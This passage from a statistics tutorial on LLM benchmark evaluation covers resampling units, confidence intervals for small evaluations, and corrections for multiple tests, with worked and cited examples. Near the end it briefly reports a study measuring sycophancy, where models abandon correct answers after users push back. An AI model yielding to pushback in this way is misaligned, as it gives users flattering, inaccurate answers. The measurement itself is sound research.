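If the families vary too, she can ignore the individual standard errors, because the spread of the eight gains already includes the item noise. The gains have a standard deviation of 3.6 points, and dividing by √8 gives a standard error of 1.28. Because she estimated the standard deviation from only eight gains, she uses the t distribution's multiplier of 2.36 instead of 1.96.

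| Method | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Items vary, families fixed | 0.66 | 2.0 to 4.5 |
| Families vary, t interval | 1.28 | 0.2 to 6.3 |
| Families vary, cluster bootstrap | 1.20 | 0.9 to 5.6 |
| Hierarchical bootstrap | 1.37 | 0.6 to 5.9 |

(The bootstrap intervals are normal approximations.)

The two questions have such different answers because the modification helps some families much more than others. In the partial pooling calculation, the estimated variance of the true gains was about 9.6 and the average item noise was 3.5. Nearly three-quarters of the uncertainty about families in general therefore comes from which families she chose. Adding items can't reduce that part, so even with unlimited items in each of the eight families, the standard error would still be about 1.1 points.

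Each interval answers a different question. If a company's release policy requires an average improvement on these eight families, the interval from 2.0 to 4.5 is the right one, because the wider interval would add uncertainty about families that the policy doesn't cover. But if the headline is that the model is safer across a wide range of behaviours, readers will expect similar results from other tests, and only the wider interval accounts for variation between families. Even the wider interval assumes that the eight families are a fair sample of that range. If the evaluator left out a family because she expected a loss there, resampling the others won't reveal the omission.

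The two intervals measure different uncertainties, so an evaluator also shouldn't present them in a specification curve as alternative estimates of the same one. She can report both, but she should say which claim each one supports.

### Why the bootstrap is too narrow with few units

The cluster bootstrap interval is about a fifth narrower than the t interval, for two reasons. Resampling the eight gains in effect divides the sum of their squared deviations by eight instead of seven, which makes the variance too small, as in Messing's term for judges. The percentile interval also extends only about 1.96 standard errors each way, while the t interval extends 2.36. If the gains are normally distributed, a percentile bootstrap interval from eight families contains the true average about 89% of the time instead of 95%.

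The hierarchical bootstrap comes closer to the t interval here, but only by luck. The observed gains already contain item noise, and redrawing the items adds it a second time, which in these data roughly offsets the interval's narrowness. With thousands of items per family, redrawing them would add almost nothing, and the interval would again be too narrow.

The percentile bootstrap does not work with only three units. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ran 12 models three times each on tasks that require long chains of exact steps, such as permutation puzzles. They did not bootstrap the three runs because there are only ten distinct ways to redraw three values. (Eight families can be redrawn in 6,435 ways.) The chance of drawing the lowest run all three times is 1/27, or 3.7%, which is more than 2.5%, so the lower end of the 95% interval is always the lowest score. Likewise,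 the upper end is always the highest. The range of three runs contains the median of all possible runs only 75% of the time.

Guo and colleagues report standard deviations instead. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, solved 18.4% of the harder puzzles, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points across three runs. A 95% t interval for the average of those runs would be wider, extending about 2.5 standard deviations each way, from 14.7% to 22.1%. It would account only for variation between reruns on the same puzzles. For their statistical comparison of different error models, they used the 5,000 individual puzzles as units.

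### Small evaluations and the normal approximation

The formula-based interval can also fail when there are few items. It relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent scores is approximately normally distributed. To test how many items are enough, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1. For each accuracy, they simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), 80,000 in all, and counted how often different intervals contained the true accuracy.

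With 100 items, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The percentile bootstrap interval also contained it less than 95% of the time, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval did well at all sample sizes tested. The Wilson interval includes every accuracy that a test wouldn't reject when the standard error is calculated from that accuracy. The Bayesian interval starts by treating all accuracies as equally likely.

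The problem is clearest with a perfect score. If a model answers all 20 items correctly, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same interval because every resample contains only correct answers. The Wilson interval runs from 83.9% to 100%, and the Bayesian interval from 83.9% to 99.9%.

Bowyer and colleagues call the poor coverage a "fairly catastrophic failure", which seems too strong for 100 items, where the interval misses 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. That figure also averages over accuracies near 0 and 1, where the approximation is worst. Their warning matters more for grouped items. In a second simulation, where each group had its own success rate, neither the usual nor the clustered formula gave correct coverage in small data sets. An evaluator with few passages therefore can't rely on Miller's correction. Bowyer and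 colleagues recommend a Bayesian model that estimates the variation between groups.

They also argue that evaluators should analyse each subtask of a large benchmark separately, because items from different subtasks come from different distributions. This is stricter than necessary for a headline average. The standard error of 0.66 above requires only that the items are independent and that each family's standard error is sound, so the eight families can differ. An average over many small subtasks can also be approximately normally distributed even when none of the individual subtask scores are.

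### Planning by the number of sources

If there are few groups, it is better to address this before running the evaluation. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measures how much precision an evaluator loses by drawing the same number of problems from fewer sources. One test used GSM-Symbolic, which creates many versions of a school mathematics problem from one template by changing details such as names and numbers. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems, repeatedly drew sets of 100 and checked how often each interval contained the score on the whole pool.

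| Templates × versions | Standard deviation of the score, in points | Coverage of the usual 95% interval | Coverage of the cluster bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval was about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the score's standard deviation more than tripled. Its error was far larger than the one Bowyer and colleagues found with 100 independent items. The cluster bootstrap interval was much better but still too narrow with ten templates, partly because Qiu had split them among three difficulty levels, leaving only three or four to redraw at each level.

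The bootstrap did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software repositories. Its interval contained the right score 53% of the time with 40 tasks from two repositories, but never contained it with 40 tasks from one, because every resample drew the same repository and was therefore identical.

Qiu corrects for this by estimating the variation between sources from other data. On GSM-Symbolic, a pilot with 15 other questions gave a ρ of 0.74. With ten versions per template, the square root of the design effect is then √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or about 2.8. Widening the usual interval by such factors brought coverage to between 93% and 98% in the designs with repeated templates. But coverage was only 76% with ten templates when the score counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

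For SWE-bench, the published results of earlier systems can serve as pilot data. Results from ten of these systems were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new system to within 3%, provided that the tasks came from at least two repositories. Repositories differ much less than templates do, with a typical ρ of 0.034, so drawing tasks from only a few repositories loses less precision than drawing them from only a few templates. Forty tasks from two repositories give about as precise an estimate as 26 tasks drawn at random.

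The evaluator with eight families could plan in the same way. Spreading the same total number of items over 16 families instead of eight would lower the standard error for families in general from 1.28 to about 1.02, assuming the new families differed as much as the old ones. Doubling the items in the original eight would lower it only to about 1.19.

Qiu also gives an example in which resampling groups would be a mistake. The MATH-500 benchmark can be divided into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When Qiu drew 12 combinations at random and used all their problems, the usual interval covered the right score 58% of the time, and widening it by the design effect raised this to 95%. When every draw had the same mix of combinations, the usual interval covered the right score 99% of the time. An evaluator who always uses the same eight families is in the second situation, as long as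 she makes claims only about those eight.

### One result, p = 0.001 and p = 0.13

The evaluation in *When Should LLMs Reason?* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the resampling unit can matter. The paper presents a router that chooses whether a model should answer directly, respond to a standard prompt or reason step by step. The router bases its choice on how uncertain the model is about each of the first 64 tokens of a trial answer. It is meant to generate less text than a model that always reasons step by step, with little or no loss of accuracy.

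Xia and colleagues compared a router with constant step-by-step reasoning on 23,061 items from 15 benchmarks. They resampled individual items 1,000 times, using the same draw for every method. In a second analysis, they randomly flipped the signs of the 15 benchmark differences 10,000 times. The differences below are the router's accuracy minus that of constant step-by-step reasoning, in points.

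| Model | All items pooled (p, items redrawn) | Benchmarks weighted equally (p, signs flipped) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.32 (0.001) | −0.88 (0.13) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.00 (0.001) | −2.42 (0.014) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.81 (0.001) | −0.38 (0.54) |
| Qwen3-4B | −3.94 (0.001) | −4.01 (below 0.001) |

For Llama-3.2-3B, the loss of accuracy is highly significant in one analysis and not significant in the other. The analyses differ in their estimand as well as their resampling unit, because pooling gives large benchmarks more weight. The smaller estimate explains some of the higher p-value.

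Another of their comparisons shows that the resampling unit matters by itself. In one version of the router, the model also answers directly, and the researchers use the answer key to pick the better of the two answers. This version can't be deployed, but it measures what a perfect selector could achieve. With Llama-3.1-8B, its advantage over constant reasoning grows from 1.93 points in the pooled data to 2.63 with equal weights, yet the p-value rises from 0.001 to 0.11.

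Every p-value in the item-level analysis is 0.001, about the lowest that 1,000 resamples can give, so these values don't show which results are strongest. The benchmark-level test is limited by having only 15 benchmarks, which may not be independent. Two are the easy and hard parts of one science test, and two more are the deductive and abductive parts of one logic test.

Resampling larger units usually makes developers' claims harder to support, because they want to show a significant gain. Here it makes the claim easier to support, because the router looks best if there is no significant loss. Xia and colleagues describe the router's accuracy on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B as comparable to constant reasoning, and note that the benchmark-level tests found no significant difference. But for Llama-3.2-3B, a p-value of 0.13 from 15 benchmarks implies a 95% interval of roughly −2.1 to +0.3 points.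 A 2-point loss is possible, so the result doesn't establish equivalence. The item-level analysis is more relevant to the 15 benchmarks actually tested, and it shows a small but real loss.

### When the claim is about models

Researchers often test several models and draw a conclusion about language models in general. The resampling unit is then the model, and studies rarely include enough models. A two-sided sign-flip test cannot reach p < 0.05 with four models, and with six, the number Gringras tested, it can do so only if all six change in the same direction.

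*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that checks the chemical facts in a model's answer against databases. When a check fails, the program gives the model the correct value and has it answer again. Four models answered 528 prompts, and the headline results pooled all four. The pooled results aren't independent, because a rare compound that one model gets wrong may be hard for the others too. The researchers therefore retested the headline results with a cluster bootstrap, which resampled whole prompts 10,000 times and kept all four models' results for each prompt together.

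| Type of fact | Answers fixed | Answers broken | Net gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 86 | 6 | +80 (62 to 99) |
| Formation energy | 45 | 18 | +27 (14 to 40) |
| Crystal space group | 5 | 7 | −2 (−10 to 5) |

The two significant results stayed significant, and the result for space groups was not significant in either analysis. Grouping by prompt made little difference. Treating all 444 molecular-formula results as independent would give an interval of about 63 to 97.

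The retest accounts for variation in the choice of prompts but keeps the four models fixed. By model, the net gains on molecular formulas were +1 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0 for GPT-5.5, +23 for DeepSeek v4 Pro and +58 for Qwen3-235B. If these four were treated as a sample of models in general, a 95% t interval for the average gain per model would run from about −23 to +64. The benefit also doesn't carry over automatically to other models. A fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, got half of the formulas wrong at baseline, but the program corrected almost none of these errors because the model wrote formulas with subscript characters that the program couldn't read.

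Polat and colleagues explain the differences in how much the program helps each model by how many errors the model makes and how many of them the program detects. They don't claim that the program helps every model. With only a few models, this kind of explanation is more useful than an average, because readers can check whether it applies to the model they plan to use.

### Leaving out one family at a time

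An evaluator with few families can also recompute the headline result leaving out one family at a time. In the invented data, the results range from 2.43 points without family A to 4.00 points without family H, the same two results as in the multiverse example.

The range from 2.43 to 4.00 is much narrower than the interval from 0.2 to 6.3 because the averages share most of their data, and it should not be read as a confidence interval. The jackknife formula converts the spread of these averages into a standard error, but for a simple average it gives the same 1.28.

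The check can show which family the conclusion depends on. Without family A, the t interval for families in general runs from −0.3 to 5.2, which includes zero. The interval that allows only items to vary runs from 1.2 to 3.7, which excludes zero. The claim about the tested families therefore holds without A, but extending it to families in general depends on including A.

The per-benchmark results of Xia and colleagues provide a real example. A simpler version of their router picks one way of answering for a whole benchmark. On Llama-3.2-3B, it is 0.33 points less accurate than constant step-by-step reasoning when all items are pooled, but about 0.20 points more accurate when the 15 benchmarks count equally. This apparent gain comes entirely from GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, where the router scored 30.8% and constant reasoning scored 24.8%, no better than guessing among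 four answer options. Without GPQA, the equally weighted difference is −0.22 points. All of these overall differences are small compared with the variation between benchmarks.

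## Which tests to correct together, and how strictly

Suppose the evaluator wants to know which of the eight invented families the modified model improved on. She tests each family separately, allowing only its items to vary, and gets eight p-values. If the modification did nothing, her chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Once she has chosen which tests to correct together and which kind of error to limit, the arithmetic of the correction is settled. Published evaluations differ mainly in which tests they include.

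### Holm's procedure

A correction family is the set of tests whose p-values an analyst adjusts together. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in that set. Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, gave a method that keeps this rate at 5% or lower for any number of tests m:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is larger than that, stop, because no test is significant.
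3. Otherwise, declare it significant and compare the next p-value with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value that misses its threshold. That test and all those after it are not significant.

In the invented data, family A has p = 0.0009, which is below 0.05/8 = 0.0063. Family B has p = 0.0043, below 0.05/7 = 0.0071, and family C has p = 0.0069, below 0.05/6 = 0.0083. Family D has p = 0.019, which is above 0.05/5 = 0.010, so the procedure stops there and only families A, B and C are significant.

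Analysts often report adjusted p-values, which they can compare directly with 0.05. They multiply the smallest p-value by m (the number of tests), the next smallest by m − 1, and so on, capping each result at 1. If a result is smaller than the one before it, they raise it to match, because a test can't pass once one with a smaller p-value has failed.

Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 0.05. To see why, suppose m₀ of the m null hypotheses are true and the procedure rejects at least one of them. All the hypotheses it rejected before the first true one were false, so at least m₀ tests remained at that point, and the threshold was at most 0.05/m₀. A false positive is therefore possible only if at least one of the m₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value of 0.05/m₀ or less. Each has at most a 0.05/m₀ chance of this, and the chance that at least one of several events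 happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, which here is at most 0.05. The proof doesn't assume that the tests are independent, so it covers probes that share items, judges or models.

### Bonferroni, Benjamini–Hochberg and Westfall–Young

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests. It limits the same error rate as Holm's procedure under the same conditions, but it never detects an effect that Holm's procedure misses. Its advantages are that a reader can apply it to one test without seeing the other p-values, and that it comes with matching confidence intervals.

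In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed instead to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. Their procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, and declares the results with the k smallest p-values significant. Family D passes because its p-value, 0.019, is the fourth smallest and is below 4 × 0.05/8 = 0.025.

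| Evaluation family | Uncorrected p | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0009 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| B | 0.0043 | 0.034 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| C | 0.0069 | 0.055 | 0.041 | 0.018 |
| D | 0.019 | 0.15 | 0.093 | 0.037 |
| E | 0.046 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.073 |
| F | 0.21 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| H | 0.29 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| G | 0.44 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| **Significant** | **5** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

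(The adjusted values come from unrounded p-values.)

The looser standard suits screening for results to follow up. If an evaluator screens 1,000 probes and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure returns 100, she can expect about five or fewer to be false. That is fine if she plans to retest all 100, but less suitable if she intends to put one in a headline. The guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively dependent in certain ways. A version that holds under any dependence divides the thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. For eight tests, the divisor is about 2.7.

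Westfall and Young (1993), in *Resampling-Based Multiple Testing*, kept the stricter error rate but accounted for the overlap between tests. Their step-down method first adjusts the smallest p-value, using the same calculation on relabelled data as in the example with three specifications. The analyst then repeats the calculation for the next smallest p-value using only the remaining tests, and stops at the first test that fails, as in Holm's procedure.

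The eight families have separate items, so their tests are practically independent and this method gains almost nothing, lowering Family C's adjusted p-value only from 0.0413 to 0.0406. It gains much more when tests are strongly correlated, as when an evaluator scores the same responses with a dozen judge prompts. The method requires that the p-values of tests with no real effect have the same joint distribution whether or not other tests have real effects. This can fail when an analyst compares several models in pairs and shuffles all their labels together, because one very different model then changes the reference distribution for comparisons between the others.

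### Three significant families and a non-significant average

The gains in families A, B and C remain significant after Holm's correction, but the sign-flip test on the average over all eight families gave p = 0.055. The results differ because the tests use different resampling units. The separate tests vary only the items, so the losses in G and H don't affect the results for A, B and C, whereas the test on the average varies the families, so those losses weaken the evidence for an overall improvement. The evaluator can claim an improvement on A, B and C, but not on behaviours of this kind in general.

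The average gain can also be significant when no single family's gain is. If each of the eight gains were 1.5 standard errors, each family would have p = 0.13, so none would be significant even before correction. But because all eight gains would have the same sign, the sign-flip test on the average would give p = 0.008.

### Tests that can never pass

Holm's first threshold can be lower than the smallest p-value a test can produce. Suppose an evaluator compares old and new versions of eight models on eight probes, and runs a two-sided sign-flip test for each probe with the models as units. The smallest possible p-value is 2/256, or 0.0078, but the first threshold is 0.0063. Even if all eight models improved on all eight probes, no result would be significant under Holm's procedure.

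Under Benjamini–Hochberg, by contrast, all eight probes would be significant, because the largest p-value only has to be below 0.05. All eight would also be significant under Westfall–Young if the evaluator reversed each model's sign on all probes together. Only the observed pattern and its mirror image would then give a p-value as small as 0.0078, so the adjusted p-value would be 0.0078 for every probe. If she prefers Holm, she needs a ninth model or one-sided tests.

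Too few random draws cause the same problem. In *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran 90 tests, so the first threshold was 0.05/90, or 0.00056. Earlier drafts used a bootstrap with 500 draws, which could not give a p-value below 0.004, so none of the 90 tests could have passed. The researchers switched to 100,000 random sign flips per test, which can give p-values as low as 0.00001.

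### What belongs in one correction family

A sensible rule is to correct together every test that could have been the headline result. If the evaluator would have led with family F had it shown the largest gain, F's test belongs in the correction, even though she ends up writing about family A. A test of whether the judge agrees with human labels can be left out, because she would never have led with it.

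Under the same rule, some claims need no correction. Suppose a company will release a model only if it improves significantly on all eight families. Because the model has to pass every test, adding tests can't make it more likely to be released. If there is any family on which it hasn't truly improved, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that family's test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all eight. For the same reason, the two one-sided tests used in equivalence testing need no correction.

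Chandrahas reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models, from Llama 3 8B at 69.4% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 89.9%. Ranking nine models implies an order for all 36 pairs, not only the eight neighbouring pairs, so Chandrahas applied Holm's procedure to all 36. Three of the neighbouring pairs could not be separated: GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

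All three have an adjusted p-value of 0.065, although their gaps are 1.3, 1.0 and 0.8 points. They tie because an adjusted p-value can't be smaller than the one before it. The other 33 pairs had passed, so the smallest of the three remaining p-values was multiplied by three. It must have been about 0.022 to give 0.065. The products for the other two were no larger, so both were raised to the same value. The usual formula suggests that all three gaps would have been significant if tested alone.

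Correcting for all 36 pairs instead of only the eight neighbouring ones made little difference under Holm's method. If Chandrahas had corrected for only those eight, five would have passed and the same three would have failed, again with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Holm's thresholds depend only on how many tests are still undecided, so including obvious effects hardly changes the results of the other tests. Under the Bonferroni correction, the first of the three would have had an adjusted p-value of 0.78 with 36 tests and 0.17 with eight.

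Because the item-level results for these models aren't public, Chandrahas rebuilt each model's answers from its total score and used unpaired tests. Paired tests might detect differences between more of the models.

Under Benjamini–Hochberg, including obvious effects loosens the thresholds for the other tests. Suppose the evaluator adds 30 tests of effects the modification was certain to have, such as a change in answer length in 30 settings, and all have p-values near zero. In the ranking by p-value, family E moves from fifth of eight to 35th of 38. Its threshold rises from 0.031 to 0.04605, so its p-value of 0.0455 becomes significant. Under Holm's procedure, the 30 obvious effects pass first, and E fails as before. An evaluator who uses the false discovery rate therefore has to justify including the easy tests as well as the hard ones.

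### Ninety tests, and how many findings

Chang and colleagues gave four models 253 exchanges between investors and Japanese companies. The models rated each company's answer on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment, under five versions of the rating instructions and at three temperatures. The 90 tests come from comparing accuracy within all six pairs of models in each of the 15 settings.

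| Correction | Significant tests out of 90 |
|---|---|
| None | 41 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 17 |
| Holm | 5 |

If no models differed in any setting, we would expect about 4.5 tests to be significant without correction, so most of the 41 significant results are probably real differences. The five that remain significant after Holm's procedure come from two comparisons repeated at different temperatures. Three compare GPT-5.4 with Qwen3-235B under the same instructions at the three temperatures, and two compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 with Qwen3-235B under another set of instructions at two temperatures. The repeats are hardly separate findings, because changing the temperature alters some answers but leaves the items and instructions the same.

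This overlap makes the study a good candidate for Westfall–Young. For any pair of models, an analyst could swap the two models' labels on an item in all 15 settings at once, which would preserve the similarity between the settings. Holm's procedure doesn't use that similarity, so it corrects 15 nearly identical tests as strictly as if they were 15 separate chances of a false positive.

Chang and colleagues also corrected for only the six comparisons in their main setting, and none was significant. The smallest p-value, for Claude Sonnet 4.6 against Qwen3-235B, was 0.012, above the threshold of 0.0083. This result is the relevant one for whether the models differ in the main setting. The 90-test analysis is better evidence that a difference appears under some instructions.

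### When a stricter correction favours the claim

Stricter correction makes it harder to claim an effect and easier to claim that there is none. *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model offers useful help that the user hasn't asked for. One of its three probes, Recovery, tests the model just after the user has signalled that the task is finished. The model passes if it adds something new and useful, based on a detail the user mentioned earlier. The researchers claim that Recovery measures something that existing benchmarks largely miss.

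They computed the correlations between their three probes and six standard benchmarks across 16 models. The nine measures make 36 pairs.

| Pairs | Uncorrected | Benjamini–Hochberg | Holm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two standard benchmarks | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| The two other probes with standard benchmarks | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Recovery with standard benchmarks | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

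Harfi and colleagues call the fall to zero the statistical version of their claim, but their warning that 16 models is a small number deserves more weight. Of all 36 pairs, 26 passed, so the next p-value had to be below 0.05/10, which with 16 models requires a correlation of about 0.65. Recovery's average correlation with the standard benchmarks was 0.51. For a single correlation of that size, the 95% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.80, so failing to reach significance is little evidence that the relationship is weak.

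Comparing the correlations directly gives much better evidence. The standard benchmarks correlate with one another at 0.83 on average, and Harfi and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.08 to 0.57 for the gap between that figure and Recovery's average. The interval excludes zero, so Recovery seems less closely related to the standard benchmarks than they are to one another. This conclusion doesn't depend on how many tests share a correction family.

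### Intervals for ranks

Corrected comparisons can also give each model on a leaderboard an interval for its rank. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it. In Chandrahas's reanalysis, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o could each be first or second out of nine, and Llama 3 405B is third.

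Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, built such intervals for 15 models on MMLU, using Holm's procedure on one-sided tests. They distinguish a 95% chance that one particular model's interval contains its true rank from a 95% chance that every model's interval does. The first guarantee requires correcting only for that model's comparisons with the 14 others, which is 28 tests if both directions count. The second requires correcting for all 15 × 14 = 210 tests.

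A developer who wants to know where her own model stands can use the first kind of guarantee, because she picked the model before seeing the table. A journalist who picks whichever model came top needs the second kind, because the top model is more likely than most to have been lucky.

In Neuhof and Benjamini's results, how clearly the models could be ranked depended heavily on the resampling unit. They had each model's answers to 100 questions in each of 57 subjects, under 100 versions of the prompt. When they treated every combination of question and prompt as a separate unit, each of the 15 models had a single possible rank. With the 57 subjects as units, many intervals overlapped, and three models could have been fourth from the top. The ranks were clear again with prompts as units, even when the researchers used only 57 prompts to match the number of subjects. The ranking is therefore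 fairly secure for the subjects tested but much less so for new ones, and no multiple-testing correction would have revealed this.

Neuhof and Benjamini also show how to build a margin into rank intervals, so that one model counts as better or worse than another only if the gap is significantly larger than, for example, 2 points.

### Correction families defined afterwards

Choosing the list of tests after seeing the results gives an evaluator the same freedom as choosing the analysis. In *Reading Too Much into Context*, Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) disclose that they did this. They asked eight models to choose between a more cautious and a less cautious action in 24 everyday work tasks, such as whether to try a new method on a small batch first. Each model answered under three conditions: with no extra material, after reading a report of failures at other organisations, and after reading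 a report of smooth operation there. On average, reports of failure lowered the rate of less cautious choices by 24.6 points, and reports of smooth operation raised it by 25.3.

Zheng and colleagues applied Holm's procedure within eight "retrospectively defined" correction families, which contain between two and 72 tests each and 158 in total. Each correction family has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, so the chance of at least one across the study could be as high as 40%. They state that they control the error within each correction family and not across all of them. They grouped tests by the question each addresses, which is reasonable. Their decision to also put models with public weights and models without them in separate correction families is easier to dispute. They did so because developers may train and deploy the two kinds differently.

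Splitting the 16 tests into separate correction families probably changes whether one result passes. Reports of smooth operation raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of less cautious choices by 17.0 points, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 33.1, which suggests a one-sided p-value of about 0.02. The other five tests in its family have much stronger effects and pass first, so its p-value only has to be below 0.05. If all 16 tests had been corrected together, at least three weaker effects would have remained to be tested along with it, and its p-value would have had to be below 0.0125. The study's main conclusion doesn't depend on the grouping, because most of the 16 effects are strong enough to pass either way.

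Correcting only the promising tests is a more serious problem. Suppose an evaluator runs 100 independent tests of effects that don't exist, picks the nine smallest p-values, and applies Holm's procedure to those nine. The first threshold is 0.05/9, or 0.0056. The chance that at least one of the 100 p-values is that small is 1 − (1 − 0.0056)¹⁰⁰, or about 43%. Holm's proof assumes that each true null hypothesis on the list has at most a 5% chance of a p-value below 0.05. That assumption fails when tests are chosen for their small p-values. She would have to correct for all 100 tests, or run the nine again on new data.

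*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) measures how often 11 models change an answer after a user pushes back, compared with a replay without the pushback. Huang and Zhang chose their nine headline tests after computing the estimates in a first analysis, and they state that Holm's procedure "controls multiplicity among the nine, not their selection".

All nine tests are significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.004 or lower. No bootstrap draw crossed zero in any test (2,000 draws for eight of them and 4,000 for the ninth), so every p-value is as low as the method allows. The values therefore reflect the number of draws more than the strength of the evidence.

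Selection can hardly explain the largest effects. When a user states a contrary opinion fairly confidently, models change their answers 39.7 percentage points more often on questions where they were nearly undecided than on questions where they had always given the same answer. The 95% interval runs from 34.8 to 44.8, so the estimate is about 16 standard errors from zero and would remain significant even after correcting for a million tests.

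The ninth test is less secure. In arithmetic problems, one model was 27.4 points more likely to abandon an answer it rarely gave than one it usually gave, even without pressure from a user. The main interval, from 18.4 to 36.7, treats the five levels of difficulty as fixed. Resampling the levels themselves widens the interval to between 1.3 and 62.4, which implies a p-value of about 0.044. The result would still pass Holm's procedure as the last of nine tests, but it could fail if the correction included even one other test that the researchers might have chosen.

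Huang and Zhang also collected new data. Their first headline test concerned two kinds of pushback, in which the user either states the opposite opinion or merely disputes the answer. Model rankings agreed much better within each kind than between them, a difference of 0.86 on a correlation scale. On 80 new items with reworded pushback, the difference was 0.65, with an interval from 0.44 to 0.78. The drop may be due to the rewording, selection or chance, but the effect clearly survives, which no correction of the original p-values could have shown.

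### The largest of many cells

A headline about the largest change in a table is a selected result, even if the researchers ran no formal tests. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had judge models score 49 models from 1 to 10 on nine dimensions of how they support people in distress. On one dimension, knowing when not to give advice, the score fell by 2.44 points between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, while the average over all nine fell by 0.32. If the dimensions count equally, this one accounts for about 85% of the fall in the average, and the other eight hardly changed on average.

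For example, a table of changes on nine dimensions over 22 steps from one model to its successor has 198 cells. If nothing had changed and the cells were independent, the largest drop would typically be about 2.7 standard errors. Tested as if it were the only cell, that drop would have a one-sided p-value below 0.004. After correction for all 198 cells, a drop has to be about 3.5 standard errors to be significant.

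A permutation test can make this correction. The analyst repeatedly shuffles the labels of the older and newer model in each comparison, keeping all nine scores of a conversation together, and records the largest drop in each shuffled table. The p-value is the share of shuffles, counting the observed table as one, in which the largest drop is at least as big as the observed one. This is the first step of Westfall–Young, using the size of the drop instead of the p-value. If some cells are much noisier than others, she should first divide each drop by its standard error, because otherwise the largest drop will mostly come from the noisiest cells.

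Even if the largest cell passes such a test, it probably overestimates the effect, because luck helped make it the largest. Huang and colleagues repeated the comparison with three other models playing the user. The drop persisted with all three but was smaller than the original, averaging 1.77 points and ranging from 1.38 to 2.22. They also rescored the original conversations with a longer, 11-dimension rubric and found a drop of 2.53. The rescoring is weaker evidence against luck, because it keeps any luck in the original conversations.

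Correcting for multiple comparisons can't show that the judges measured the right thing. Huang and colleagues concede that the judges' scores correlate with human ratings at only about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better, and that their checks don't replace a human study with the same rubric. A change in GPT-5's style could lower the judges' scores without making the model less helpful to people in distress, and the drop would still be statistically significant.

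### Rothman's case against any adjustment

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman rejected all of these corrections in *No Adjustments Are Needed for Multiple Comparisons* (1990). He argued that routine adjustment assumes chance explains everything in the data, which no empirical researcher believes. Adjusting to avoid false positives also means missing more real effects, and he thought scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. He also thought that not adjusting would lead to fewer mistakes when the data are observations of nature rather than random numbers.

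The drawback he describes is considerable. Evaluators often plan a test to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size at the 0.05 level. At the first Holm threshold, that chance falls to about 53% for eight tests and about 26% for 90. In the invented data, D and E fail Holm's procedure, though their gains of 4 and 3 points may well be real.

It also seems strange that the evidence for a gain in family D should depend on whether the evaluator tested family G. The items in D and the model's answers to them are the same either way.

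His first argument is weaker against Holm's procedure than against a single test of whether anything has changed. Holm's proof covers any mixture of true and false null hypotheses, so an analyst can use the procedure while believing most of the effects are real.

The better objection to Rothman's policy is that a headline is a selected result. The policy works reasonably well if the researcher reports every comparison and the reader gives each one equal attention. A report that leads with the largest of eight gains breaks the second condition, because it draws attention to that gain only for being the largest. The evidence about family D doesn't depend on G, but the chance that some family will produce an impressive headline depends on how many the evaluator tested. Partial pooling is a compromise because it shrinks the selected estimate.

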